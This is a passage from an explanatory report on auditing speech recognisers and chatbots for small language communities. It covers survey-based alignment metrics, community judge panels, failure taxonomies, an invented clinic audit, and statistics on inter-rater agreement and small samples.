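Corrections can fall because a system has improved or because people have given up on it. Cunningham and colleagues describe how the second problem can reinforce itself. People who lose trust in a recogniser use it less and send fewer corrections, so its developers have less to work with. The system then serves those people even worse, while the number of recorded complaints keeps falling.

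The number of reports therefore means little without the number of users. A drop from 50 corrections a month to 5 probably means the system has improved if use has stayed the same, but not if use has also dropped by 90%. Cunningham and colleagues suggest tracking complaints and how many people abandon the system or opt out, and holding short interviews. A small pilot, which Petti and colleagues recommend before a wider release, makes this easier because the developers know whom to ask. They could, for example, phone the people who tried the tool once and never came back.

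### Before and after corrections

None of the projects above measured the whole process, from a user's complaint to an improved system and a reply to the user. Te Hiku probably came closest. Its specialists caught the *wh* fault, and the error rate fell after the team added more data, but those specialists were staff.

The best before-and-after figures come from the same Bambara work. Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues (2025), in *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP*, trained a recogniser further on 98 hours of speech with transcripts that native speakers had corrected. They tested it on recordings from the same collection and on Nyana Eval, a smaller benchmark that includes noisy street interviews and radio:

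| Test | Word error rate before | Word error rate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same collection | 43.1% | 29.1% |
| Nyana Eval | 40.8% | 36.1% |

The improvement on unfamiliar recordings was about a third as large. The new model also made better first drafts, and the time needed to correct an hour of speech fell from 36 hours to 17. Practice may account for part of this drop, and the 36-hour figure assumes that everyone worked a full eight-hour day. Even so, the feedback loop is useful because each round of corrections makes the next one faster.

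A system can incorporate corrections much faster when it adapts to a single speaker. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) tested captions for 12 deaf and hard-of-hearing people who read scripts aloud. After each round of corrections and new recordings, the system updated that person's model in less than a minute. Over five rounds, the median word error rate fell from 49.5% to 34.5%, and every participant's final model outperformed two fixed models. Each participant was teaching the system only their own voice, so nobody had to decide which form was right for a whole language.

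In Mali, native speakers also judged the recognisers on Nyana Eval. They gave the highest rating to a different model, one trained on everyday speech, although its word error rate was worse (39.4% against 36.1%). The corrected recordings came from a collection designed to have little noise and little mixing with French. Transcribers had to replace French words with a tag unless the words had become part of Bambara. Unless the team changed those instructions, even careful corrections couldn't train the recogniser to write down the French that Malians use when they speak Bambara.

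## How a cultural-alignment audit is done

Cultural alignment is the fit between a system's output and a community's practices, values and ways of speaking, as its members judge it. A cultural-alignment audit is a planned, documented check of that fit, with named judges, criteria and consequences. It is more systematic than relying on user corrections, which reach developers one fault at a time, as users notice them.

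In much of the research on cultural alignment, researchers put survey questions to a chatbot and compare its answers with those of a country's population, without using community members as judges. Researchers can instead show community members real output and ask them what is wrong with it, which takes longer but reveals far more about a small community.

### Comparing a chatbot with a population

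The human answers often come from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed representative national samples with a standard questionnaire since 1981. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) combined 353 of the survey's questions with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center and put them to a model made by Anthropic. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave to each answer with the share of a country's respondents who chose it. Their similarity score was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over all the questions.

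Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model says yes with a probability of 80% and no with 20%, while the country's respondents split 50/50. The calculation has four steps:

1. Average the two distributions, which gives 65% yes and 35% no.
2. Measure how far each distribution is from that average. For the model this is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35) = 0.078. For the country it is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35) = 0.068.
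3. Take the mean of the two results, 0.073. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
4. Take its square root, 0.27. This is the distance, so the similarity is 0.73.

With logarithms in base 2, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) also uses it to measure how much countries differ in a set of answers, which can show whether a model has reduced those differences.

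A similarity of 0.73 is hard to interpret by itself. If a country is evenly split, a model that says yes 20% of the time gets the same score as one that says yes 80% of the time. The distance also ignores the order of the answers, so "strongly disagree" counts as no further from "agree" than "strongly agree" does. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with Asian public opinion, therefore adds a measure that takes the order into account.

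Durmus and colleagues found that the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Asking how someone from Russia would answer made its answers more similar to Russian opinion overall, but sometimes produced a caricature. About 31% of Russians said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, and 42% said it was acceptable. When answering as a Russian, the model gave 74% for unacceptable and 0.5% for acceptable.

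Models can also err by reflecting no particular country's views. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 was about equally similar to each of the six countries closest to it, as if it had learned an average view.

A model could match every percentage in a survey and still combine answers in ways that real people rarely do. People's answers to different questions are often correlated. For instance, someone's views on religion help predict their views on divorce. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that the usual measures treat each question separately, and proposes comparing the correlations between answers too.

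### When the format changes the answer

A more basic problem is that a chatbot may have no stable opinions to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time, all since replaced. They changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the answer options or having the models reply with a number instead of words.

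On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of human answers between countries was 0.114, about a third of one step on a four-point answer scale. The format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Two research teams could therefore ask the same model the same questions, list the answer options in opposite orders, and disagree about which country the model resembles.

Including a neutral answer changed the results even more. In earlier research, GPT-4o had to choose between saving lives in different countries, and the researchers concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they used a scale without a midpoint, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

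The researchers also told models to answer as people from a particular country. Even with a prompt optimised by software for this task, the models' answers were on average almost twice as far from human answers as countries' answers were from each other. Another country's answers were usually a better guide to a population's opinions than the answers of a model told to imitate that population.

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods for survey comparisons in advance, as many social scientists do, so that nobody can try several formats and publish the one that gives the most convenient result. They don't conclude that such comparisons are worthless.

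### Why national surveys miss small communities

Even if survey results were perfectly stable, a small community could learn very little from them, because national samples include so few of its members. The fifth wave of the World Values Survey required at least 1,200 interviews in most countries, from a sample representing all adults. A people that makes up 0.1% of the population would have about one respondent in a sample of that size. Reaching 100 of them would take roughly 100,000 interviews.

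The survey's designers wanted to compare whole societies, and 1,200 interviews are enough for that, but a national average should not be treated as a community's opinion. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging hides the variation within a country. The questions are also unsuitable for many purposes. For example, whether a chatbot agrees that employers should favour citizens over immigrants doesn't help predict whether it will address an elder properly.

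### Nineteen judges and 199 stories

For *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, mostly from Microsoft Research, asked members of five African communities to judge illustrated stories about living with diabetes. The team chose diabetes because diet, exercise and care depend heavily on local custom.

Seven language models wrote the stories, each in the voice of an invented person with a detailed profile covering such things as religion, work and access to food. Every story had four short paragraphs, and an image model made a picture for each one. The 19 judges, whom the researchers call culture representatives, were between 18 and 44 years old. They identified with the community, had lived in its region and regularly used its language. After a week of practice on 20 stories, they judged about 40 stories each, all set in their own community:

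1. For each paragraph and picture, they said whether it felt unconnected, connected or strongly connected to the community.
2. They highlighted the words or parts of the picture behind that judgement, marked each as connected or not, and rated how much it had influenced them.
3. They gave the whole story a score from 0 to 100. A score between 21 and 40 meant that it had some cultural details but used them weakly or generically, and a score above 80 meant strong alignment.
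4. They discussed the stories in focus groups. Each community held three sessions of about two hours, the first on stories the judges had agreed about, the second on stories that divided them, and the third on the best and worst of the whole set.

The judges made 18,805 annotations, about 25 per judge for each story, and the 15 focus groups produced some 30 hours of discussion. Pictures did worse than text. The judges marked as unconnected 26% of the details they highlighted in pictures, compared with 14% of those they highlighted in text.

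| Community | Judges | Text details that did not fit | Picture details that did not fit | Average story score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 15% | 34% | 57.4 |
| Xhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 21% | 43% | 62.8 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 4% | 15% | 76.2 |
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 11% | 13% | 65.6 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 28% | 33% | 24.5 |

The Xhosa and Xichangana rows show why counting details is not enough. Across text and pictures, judges in each community considered a little over two thirds of the highlighted details to be connected, yet the average Xhosa score was more than twice the average Xichangana score. One likely reason is that judges can't highlight what is missing.

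Differences in how communities use the scale could also explain part of the gap. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a scale while Americans readily gave high scores. Nobody has checked for such differences among these five communities, and judges agreed much more in some communities than in others. Comparing stories within a community is therefore safer than ranking the communities.

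### Five kinds of marker

From the focus groups, Ochieng and colleagues identified five kinds of detail, or "cultural markers", that judges paid attention to:

- Referential markers are names, foods, places and objects.
- Procedural markers concern how people do things, such as preparing a meal or seeking care.
- Contextual markers concern whether a detail suits the time, purpose and situation.
- Socio-geographic markers are the clinics, markets, homes and roads of a particular place.
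- Linguistic register covers dialect, tone, forms of address and switching between languages.

With a list of Hausa foods, a model can get the referential markers right. The other kinds of marker are harder because they depend on how the details fit together. One Hausa story advised boiling *tuwo shinkafa* instead of frying it. The dish is real, but the judges said nobody would fry it.

### Eight ways to fail

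The researchers also grouped the faults into eight kinds. The examples of stereotyping and of a conflict between text and picture were invented for this report, and the others come from the focus groups.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substitution | A detail from another community replaces the right one | *Sadza*, a Zimbabwean food, turned up in Kikuyu, Luo and Xhosa stories |
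| Hallucination | The model invents a practice or gives a real word a false meaning | *Umxhentso*, a traditional Xhosa dance, became a food |
| Norm violation | Someone behaves in a way the community considers wrong | A patient wears a hat in a hospital, which is disrespectful in the Xichangana community |
| Register conflation | The language variety, tone or form of address is wrong | The Portuguese in Mozambican stories used gerunds in a typically Brazilian way |
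| Forced insertion | A correct detail has no connection to the rest of the story | A story had one Kikuyu name, while everything around it came from other cultures |
| Conflict between text and picture | The two show different settings, people or practices | The text describes a village market and the picture shows a supermarket |
| Stereotyping | The model reduces the community to a few repeated images | Every woman in a set of stories carries water on her head |
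| Omission | Expected local details are missing | A story could take place anywhere |

Some of these failures are easy for an insider to spot. A Xhosa judge said of the dance described as a food, "This is not an error a human storyteller would make." Omissions are harder to notice because the story may contain no errors. One Xhosa judge described such a story as one that "anybody from any culture could narrate", and a Luo judge called another "not grounded culturally".

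Those stories would pass a checklist of mistakes, so auditors also have to ask whether the output seems to come from the community. The answer can be hard for a developer to act on. If the judges say a story is generic, the obvious fix is to add a local name and dish, which can easily turn an omission into a forced insertion. The judges would need to say what they had expected to find, as the focus group questions encouraged them to.

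### What the story study leaves open

The models wrote in English for four of the communities and in Portuguese for the Xichangana one, because people there use those languages for formal writing. The study therefore tested whether stories *about* Hausa life seemed authentic, and a model that did well might still be unable to write a decent paragraph in Hausa. A community that wants a chatbot in its own language would have to repeat the audit in that language, and would probably find more problems with register.

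The judges also did not check the health advice. Ochieng and colleagues warn that cultural alignment is not evidence that a story is medically safe, and they did not test whether readers are more likely to trust or follow an aligned story. Two people can't represent the range of Xhosa opinion. Nobody over 44 took part, although older people may have the firmest views on respectful conduct.

Of the five powers described earlier, the judges had only part of one. They gave verdicts on stories, but the researchers had already chosen the task and written the scoring scale, and no release depended on the result. The judges did have some influence over the criteria, because the lists of markers and failures came from what they said in the focus groups. The researchers also asked five AI models to score the stories, but the results were too uneven for the models to replace the human judges.

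### Thick evaluation

The focus groups resemble what Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) call thick evaluation in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. The term comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a wink. A thin description records that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains what the wink meant to the people involved. Similarly, a thin evaluation of an AI-generated picture might check whether a famous tower has the right shape, and a thick one would examine what the picture means to the people it is supposed to show.

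The researchers, who work at Google, recruited 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. The participants wrote requests for pictures of their own cultures, judged the results alone, and then discussed them in workshops of about four hours. The researchers deliberately didn't define a good representation. The participants used five criteria:

- Incorrectness: the generator could not draw the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure, correctly.
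- Missingness: a Sri Lankan participant noticed that the pictures never showed post offices, railway stations or beaches, although "we are an island".
- Specificity: an Indian participant recognised the saris in one picture as a northern style, different from a Marathi sari.
- Coherence: a picture of the Sinhalese new year combined Tamil clothes with lanterns that looked Chinese.
- Connotation: the men in pictures of Pakistan all had beards, which suggested a Western stereotype to participants.

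These overlap a good deal with the African list. Missingness is close to omission, and the saris and lanterns would probably count as substitution. Two groups of researchers working on different continents with different material found similar problems, which is a reason to think the categories are useful elsewhere, though neither team claims its list is universal.

Judges need to see many outputs together because some complaints, like the one about beards, apply only to the set. A picture of one bearded Pakistani man is accurate, and a judge who rated pictures one at a time might approve them all.

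Discussion also changed what participants wanted. In Pakistan, one person defended pictures of women in traditional clothes because most women in a bazaar dress that way. Another replied that one picture in four could show a woman from "a modern society". They disagreed about what the pictures should be for, so more facts about clothing would not have settled it. Facts helped in other cases. People from different regions learned that they celebrated Nauroz, the new year festival, in different ways, and one participant had never heard of it being celebrated in Lahore or Karachi.

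Participants sometimes could not explain why a picture was wrong, only that it had "a vibe". A form that requires a reason for every mark could lose such judgements, though a developer can do little with them until someone works out what prompted them.

Thick evaluation is slow and does not produce a score that a company can track from week to week. Qadri and colleagues accept this and want to keep thin tests for things like landmarks. They leave open how developers should use the results of the discussions, which is a serious gap because an audit is meant to have consequences.

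### Assumptions in ordinary tests

Culture also matters in tests that nobody labels as cultural. Oh and colleagues argue that every choice in an evaluation, including the task, scoring rule, language and judge, carries cultural assumptions. They cite a finding that 28% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, require culturally sensitive knowledge.

Another example is the Korean work email to a superior, which often begins with a remark about the season or the weather. A judge used to brisk English emails might mark this as padding, and a developer who trusted that judge would train the chatbot to write emails that seem rude in Korea. Test tasks can be just as culturally narrow. Test makers have used beer reviews, which are irrelevant where alcohol is illegal, and have often overlooked the millions of people who need help polishing their English.

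This argument relies on examples, and Oh and colleagues did not measure how much each choice changes the results. Many choices probably matter little, but recording who chose the tasks, who wrote the scale and what language the judges worked in takes little effort and lets a community challenge those choices later. Oh and colleagues add that recognising a cultural norm doesn't require accepting it uncritically. A community audit also makes assumptions, which some members may want to challenge.

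### Five steps for auditing speech recognition

For speech recognisers, Cunningham and colleagues propose a minimum audit that looks for three kinds of harm. Misrecognition means that the system gets the words or the speaker's request wrong. Misalignment means that the output looks plausible but loses the intended meaning. Mistrust means that people stop using the system because they find it unreliable, disrespectful or intrusive. The audit has five steps:

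1. Define where people will use the system, which language varieties they speak and how much harm a mistake could do.
2. Build a test set that includes ordinary requests, specialist vocabulary, switching between languages, idioms, polite forms and cases where the system should refuse. Report the number of speakers, the minutes of audio and the recording conditions.
3. Appoint the judges: fluent speakers of each variety, someone to calculate the error rates and, where the stakes are high, a local expert in the subject.
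4. Label each failure, keeping a wrong word separate from a changed meaning, a lost polite form or a refusal.
5. Have community judges settle disagreements and decide on repairs, with written reasons.

Their example is Yoruba, which has high, mid and low tones. Tone alone can distinguish words, such as *ọkọ* ("husband") and *ọkọ̀* ("vehicle"). As with Māori vowel marks, stripping the accents before scoring would hide these errors. Judges in a Yoruba audit would check whether the recogniser preserved the tones and whether each mistake changed the meaning. Losing a tone that separates two words counts as misrecognition, while getting the words right but missing the speaker's intention or attitude counts as misalignment.

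Hindi provides an example of misalignment. *Aap* and *tum* both mean "you", but they express different degrees of respect. A recogniser can transcribe both correctly, and a translation program can then turn both into "you". The word error rate would be zero, but a listener could not tell how respectfully the person had spoken.

The protocol, like the rest of Cunningham and colleagues' framework, is still untried. They suggest starting with three to five language communities. No one yet knows whether judges would apply the labels consistently, or whether the audit would lead developers to fix different things than word error rate alone would. Signs of mistrust, such as opting out, appear only once people are using the system, so an audit before release would have to rely on interviews and a small trial.

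For communities with few speakers, Cunningham and colleagues recommend using a smaller panel, reporting that limitation and claiming less.

### A specimen audit

The following audit is invented, but a small community could carry out a similar one. A clinic wants to offer a chatbot in a language with 4,000 speakers and two dialects. Patients would type or speak questions about appointments, medicines and care at home, and the chatbot would answer in text or synthetic speech.

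The community's language council, the clinic and the developer first agree on the scope of the audit, which is one version of the chatbot, for adult patients of this clinic. Using it in schools or replacing the underlying model would require another audit. The three parties also write down the pass rules before any judge sees an answer, so nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

For each dialect, the council appoints three speakers as judges, including at least one person over 60 and one under 30. A nurse who speaks the language checks medical safety. Two elders whom the council recognises as responsible for ceremonial knowledge handle questions about it. The clinic pays everyone by the hour.

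Outside specialists can help prepare the audit, but they can't replace these judges. For *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) worked with Inuit partners to define nine areas of Indigenous knowledge, then used software to find examples in 417 documents about the Canadian Arctic. Three researchers with close ties to Indigenous communities checked 105 passages and found that the software had put 68 in the right category. The team also plans to have community members check the results.

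The main test has 80 conversations. Sixty start with questions that patients have asked at the front desk, used with their permission. The other 20 require tact, such as replying to a message from a woman whose husband has just died. Each of the six judges works alone, highlights anything that feels wrong and can mark a whole answer as generic. At five minutes per conversation, this takes each judge just under seven hours, or 40 hours in total. The judges then spend a day together discussing the answers and looking for patterns, such as advice that always assumes the patient lives in a city.

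Restricted knowledge needs a separate test. In many communities, certain songs, stories or remedies belong to particular families or to people who have gone through a ceremony. The two elders write 20 requests for such knowledge, mentioning only things outsiders already know exist. The chatbot should decline and suggest whom to ask.

The elders record only whether the system declined to answer. They don't write down whether an answer was accurate, because a correction would put the knowledge in the developer's files. An invented answer also fails, since a learner could mistake it for real knowledge. Azin and colleagues took a similar precaution by using only published documents, deliberately leaving out sacred and undocumented knowledge. If possible, the test runs on the council's own computer, so that even the requests stay there.

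Making each of the 20 requests five times gives 100 attempts, but even a perfect result would not prove that the chatbot is safe. A chatbot that fails 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent attempts (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, 1,000 such requests a year would lead to about 30 failures. The real uncertainty is greater, because repeating a request is less informative than making a new one. The council might therefore also want the developer to block these topics with a separate filter.

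Some communities avoid hearing a person's voice for a time after their death, while others treasure old recordings. As a precaution, this audit requires the synthetic voice to come from a living speaker who has agreed in writing and has said what should happen to the voice after they die. With the families' permission, the judges ask the chatbot to speak as particular elders who have died, and it must decline. They also listen for accidental resemblance, since a voice trained on archive recordings could sound like someone's grandmother. The judges give no credit for sounding natural in this part of the test.

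| What the judges check | Pass rule | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted knowledge | The chatbot declines all 100 requests | No release |
| Medical safety | The nurse finds no dangerous answer | No release |
| Voices | The living speaker has consented, and the chatbot imitates nobody who has died | Release in text only |
| Respect and forms of address | No more than 4 of the 80 conversations contain a serious fault | The developer repairs it, and the judges test it again with new questions |
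| Dialect | The judges for each dialect approve it separately | Release only for the dialect that passed |
| Local fit | At least four of the six judges say that most answers could come from someone in the community | A three-month trial while the developer works on the answers |

The audit gives no total score, because polite answers can't make up for revealing a ceremony. Poor local fit has the mildest consequence, because a generic answer about when to take a tablet can still be useful. For a storytelling app, the community would probably make local fit a condition of release.

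The council publishes its verdict and reasons but keeps the restricted requests private. The contract has to make the verdict binding on the developer, because the verdict isn't binding by itself. In this example, until the council signs its approval, the chatbot can't go live and the clinic withholds the last third of the developer's fee.

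## When speakers disagree or are few

In the invented clinic audit, the chatbot passes on local fit if four of the six judges approve. A four-to-two vote meets that rule but doesn't show why two judges objected. They may have misread an answer, they may speak a different dialect from the other four, or they may think a chatbot shouldn't say such things at all.

### Mistakes, variation and conflict

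The spelling of one word can cause all three kinds of disagreement. Suppose several judges check a Māori reading app. One accepts *Maori* because she overlooked the missing vowel mark, a mistake she will correct when somebody points it out. Another marks *Maaori* as wrong, although many people in Waikato write long vowels with double letters. *Māori* and *Maaori* are both legitimate, and which one suits the app depends on who will read it. If the app then goes into every school in the country, somebody has to choose one spelling for all of them, and more careful judging can't settle which.

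| Source of disagreement | How to recognise it | What it calls for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistake | The judge has a change of mind after a second look | Correct the rating |
| Legitimate variation | Judges split by dialect, age, spelling tradition or religion | Accept both forms and score each group separately |
| Conflict over norms | Each side understands the other's reasons and still objects | A decision by a language authority, with the objections on record |

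*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tests a way to separate mistakes from variation. Annotators read 500 pairs of English sentences, labelled how the sentences in each pair were related, and wrote a reason for every label. In a second round, they judged whether each label made sense given its reason, which produced four judgements for each of the 1,933 reasons. If no annotator accepts the reason for a label, the label is probably a mistake, but two different labels for the same pair can both have good reasons.

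A small panel could copy this by having judges explain each low rating and having a coordinator later show the explanations, without names, to the whole panel. This can reveal conflicts over norms, where both sides usually have good reasons, but it can't resolve them.

Researchers often treat disagreement among speakers as noise and remove it before publishing a dataset. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026), a conceptual paper about Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan, argues against doing this automatically. Speakers may disagree about vocabulary, spelling, regional customs or new words, and Chang wants evaluators to document these disputes as facts about the language.

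Scoring each place separately can reveal large differences. *CODET* (2023) tested translation programs on the Basque of 21 towns and villages, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a human translation. One version of Meta's NLLB translator averaged about 17, but hardly any of the places had a score near that. In six of them, all in the small province of Soule, the translator scored between 8 and 12, while in most of the others it scored about 20 or more. The largest version did no better in Soule. That translator is now old, but an average can hide the same kind of gap in a newer one.

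### Measuring agreement

For scores on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the things judged, here stories:

Intraclass correlation = variance between stories / (variance between stories + variance due to judges)

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely numbers spread around their average. The variance due to judges includes differences in their general strictness and disagreements about particular stories. If all judges give each story the same score, the result is 1. If the result is close to 0, a score depends almost entirely on who gave it.

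Ochieng and colleagues calculated it for the overall scores in their study of AI-written stories:

| Community | Judges | One judge | Average of the panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Xhosa | 2 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Luo | 6 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

A paper on brain scans, *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain*, uses typical cut-offs for reliability: below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. By this standard, reliability was good among the Hausa judges and poor among the Xichangana judges.

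That comparison is misleading. The Xichangana scores averaged 24.5, with a standard deviation of only 4.5. The judges agreed that the stories were bad and differed only on which were slightly worse. Since the stories barely differed, even small disagreements made up most of the variation.

Suppose a judge's scores typically stray 5 points from the community's view, a variance of 25. If the stories have a standard deviation of 10, the intraclass correlation is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.80. If the stories are all about equally bad, with a standard deviation of 3.5, it drops to about 12 / (12 + 25) = 0.33, even though the judges are just as accurate. Similarly, brain researchers can raise the intraclass correlation by recruiting people of more varied ages, without making the scanner more precise.

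The figure of 0.33 doesn't cast doubt on the verdict that these stories aren't good enough, but it does mean that one judge's scores aren't reliable enough to choose the best of the 40.

Averaging several judges' scores helps with that kind of choice. If *r* is the intraclass correlation for one judge, the figure for the average of *k* judges is:

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Individual Luo and Xhosa judges were equally reliable (0.63), but the combined reliability of six Luo judges is 0.91, while that of two Xhosa judges is only 0.77. By the formula for combined reliability, it would take 19 Xichangana judges to reach 0.9, which is probably not worth the work because nobody wants the stories they would be ranking.

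A figure can also be low because one judge gives every story 10 points less than the others do, so the panel agrees on the ranking but not on the numbers. The version of the statistic that Ochieng and colleagues used counts this as disagreement, while a "consistency" version ignores it. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) explains that a consistency figure higher than the agreement figure indicates a systematic difference of this kind. The panel should then discuss what the scale means before it debates individual stories.

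High agreement doesn't show that the judges represent their community. The three Hausa judges were all women in their thirties, and the researchers recruited through referrals and professional contacts. Hausa men of 60 might agree with one another just as closely but give quite different scores.

Overall scores also don't show how differently people read. The two Xhosa judges highlighted 187 different passages that did not fit their community, but only 9 were highlighted by both, even counting partial overlaps. They didn't necessarily disagree about the rest, since each may have missed what the other saw. A third judge would probably have found many more.

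### The Basque evaluation of 2025

When a language has more speakers, developers can ask the public to compare systems. HiTZ, a research centre at the University of the Basque Country, invited Basque speakers to compare chatbots from 3 to 17 February 2025. Argia's *Txatbot hoberenaren bila* ("In search of the best chatbot") helped publicise the campaign. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports 12,890 preferences from about 1,680 participants. The project's page, HiTZ's *Latxa-Instruct* (2025), gives the same number of preferences but only 1,285 participants, and doesn't explain the difference.

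Participants wrote a question or command in Basque and read answers from two of 21 chatbots. They chose which answer had better content and which had better Basque, and could declare a tie on either. If the two choices contradicted each other, they also chose an overall winner. HiTZ asked about language separately because many models write poor Basque, a problem that is rare when people test chatbots in English.

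Most of the 21 chatbots were experimental versions of Latxa, HiTZ's adaptation of Meta's Llama 3.1. These are some of the results, on a scale where the average model scores 1,000:

| Model | Overall | Content | Language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1188 | 1183 | 1093 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1153 | 1150 | 1082 |
| Latxa, large version | 1141 | 1127 | 1083 |
| Latxa, one of the two best small versions | 1050 | 1047 | 1038 |
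| Llama 3.1, small, not adapted to Basque | 722 | 766 | 783 |

All of these now have successors. In *Zein hizkuntza eredu da hobea euskaraz*, the blogger xezpeleta lists a newer Latxa family and Kimu, a Basque model from another developer, Orai.

Asking about content and language separately was worthwhile. GPT-4o was clearly ahead of Latxa on content, but the top three models were too close on language to rank from the votes. One small Latxa version came thirteenth for content and eighth for language. A school that wants a writing aid and a clinic that wants correct answers could reasonably choose different models based on the same results.

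The vote also disagreed with some automatic test results. Claude scored higher than GPT-4o on every Basque benchmark used to test both, yet voters preferred GPT-4o. Across all the models, though, the vote and average Basque benchmark scores produced similar rankings. The vote matched tests written in Basque more closely than tests translated from English.

Anyone aged 14 or over who spoke some Basque could take part, but most participants had a university degree and a high or native level of Basque. People who left school early and people still learning Basque had little influence on the ranking. HiTZ offered prizes for activity, which attracted people who clicked quickly to win, and it had to find and ban them.

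Each participant wrote their own question, so normally no one else judged the same pair of answers, and the vote can't show how often two Basque speakers would have disagreed. Ponce, Gete and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Instruction Responses in a Low-Resource Language*, argue that researchers should test whether human judges of Basque answers are reliable instead of assuming they are.

### From preferences to a ranking

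HiTZ turned the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength, θ (theta). The probability that chatbot A beats chatbot B depends only on their two strengths:

Probability that A beats B = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

The difference θA − θB is the natural logarithm of the odds that A beats B. If A wins 70 of 100 comparisons with B, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Since ln(2.33) = 0.85, A's log-strength is 0.85 higher than B's.

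The model can also compare chatbots that voters never compared directly. If B wins 60 of 100 comparisons with a third chatbot, C, B's strength is ln(60/40) = 0.41 above C's. A's strength should therefore be 1.25 above C's, and A should beat C about 78% of the time. With 21 chatbots there are 210 possible pairs, so HiTZ had only about 61 votes per pair on average. A computer finds the set of strengths that makes all the observed votes most likely.

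The published scores are harder to interpret. Sainz and colleagues give the formula as 400 × θ + 1000 and call the scale consistent with Elo, the chess rating system, but Elo uses powers of 10 and their formula uses powers of e. Winning 70% of the time corresponds to a gap of 339 points by their formula and 147 on the Elo scale. GPT-4o's 35-point lead over Claude therefore means that it would win 52% of decided comparisons by their formula or 55% on the Elo scale, so in either case it is common to prefer Claude's answers.

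Giving each chatbot a single strength also assumes that all voters share the same preferences. Suppose 50 of the 100 voters come from the coast and choose A 45 times, and the other 50 come from inland and choose A 25 times. A wins 70 votes in total, but inland speakers show no overall preference. If 80 of the voters had come from the coast, A would have won about 82 votes and looked stronger, even though neither chatbot had changed.

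The model also measures only which chatbot is better than another, so the winner could still be too poor to use. Ties don't settle this either, because the form's instructions were to choose a tie when both answers were equally good or equally bad. A community deciding on release needs to ask directly whether the system is acceptable.

### What twenty speakers can establish

Suppose 20 speakers answer that question and 14 accept the system. That is 70%, but another 20 speakers might have given a different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeatedly drew random samples and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. One good method for small samples, the Wilson interval, has these limits:

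[*p* + z²/2*n* ± z × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*²)] / (1 + z²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.7, *n* is 20 and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The result is (0.796 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or about 48% to 85%. Community support for the system might be anywhere from slightly less than half to overwhelming.

This calculation assumes that the 20 come from a very large population. If the whole community has only 50 members, the panel includes 40% of them, and only the other 30 members' opinions are unknown. Replacing *n* with *n*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *n*), where *N* is the size of the community, accounts for this. That gives 20 × 49/30, or about 33, so these 20 opinions are as informative as about 33 from a large population.

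| Who accepts | Size of community | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 of 20 | Very large | 48% to 85% |
| 14 of 20 | 50 | 53% to 83% |
| 14 of 20 | 20 | Exactly 70%, because everyone answered |
| 70 of 100 | Very large | 60% to 78% |
| 20 of 20 | Very large | 84% to 100% |

A very small community therefore has one advantage, since it may be able to ask everybody.

All but the third row require a random sample, in which every member has the same chance of selection. Projects almost never choose validators this way. The Hula reviewers run a WhatsApp group, the researchers in the African study found judges through people they knew, and the Basque participants volunteered. People who join a panel probably have more time, more schooling and more interest in technology than their neighbours.

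This can change the result. Suppose the community of 50 has 25 members under 50 years old and 25 who are older. On the panel, 13 of 16 younger members and one of four older members accept the system, again making 14 of 20. But if each age group as a whole accepted the system at the same rate as its panelists, only 53% of the community would accept it. And four people are too few to show what the other 21 older members think.

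Without a random sample, we know only that between 14 and 44 of the 50 speakers (28% to 88%) accept the system. More ratings from the same people don't narrow this range, because everyone else's views remain unknown.

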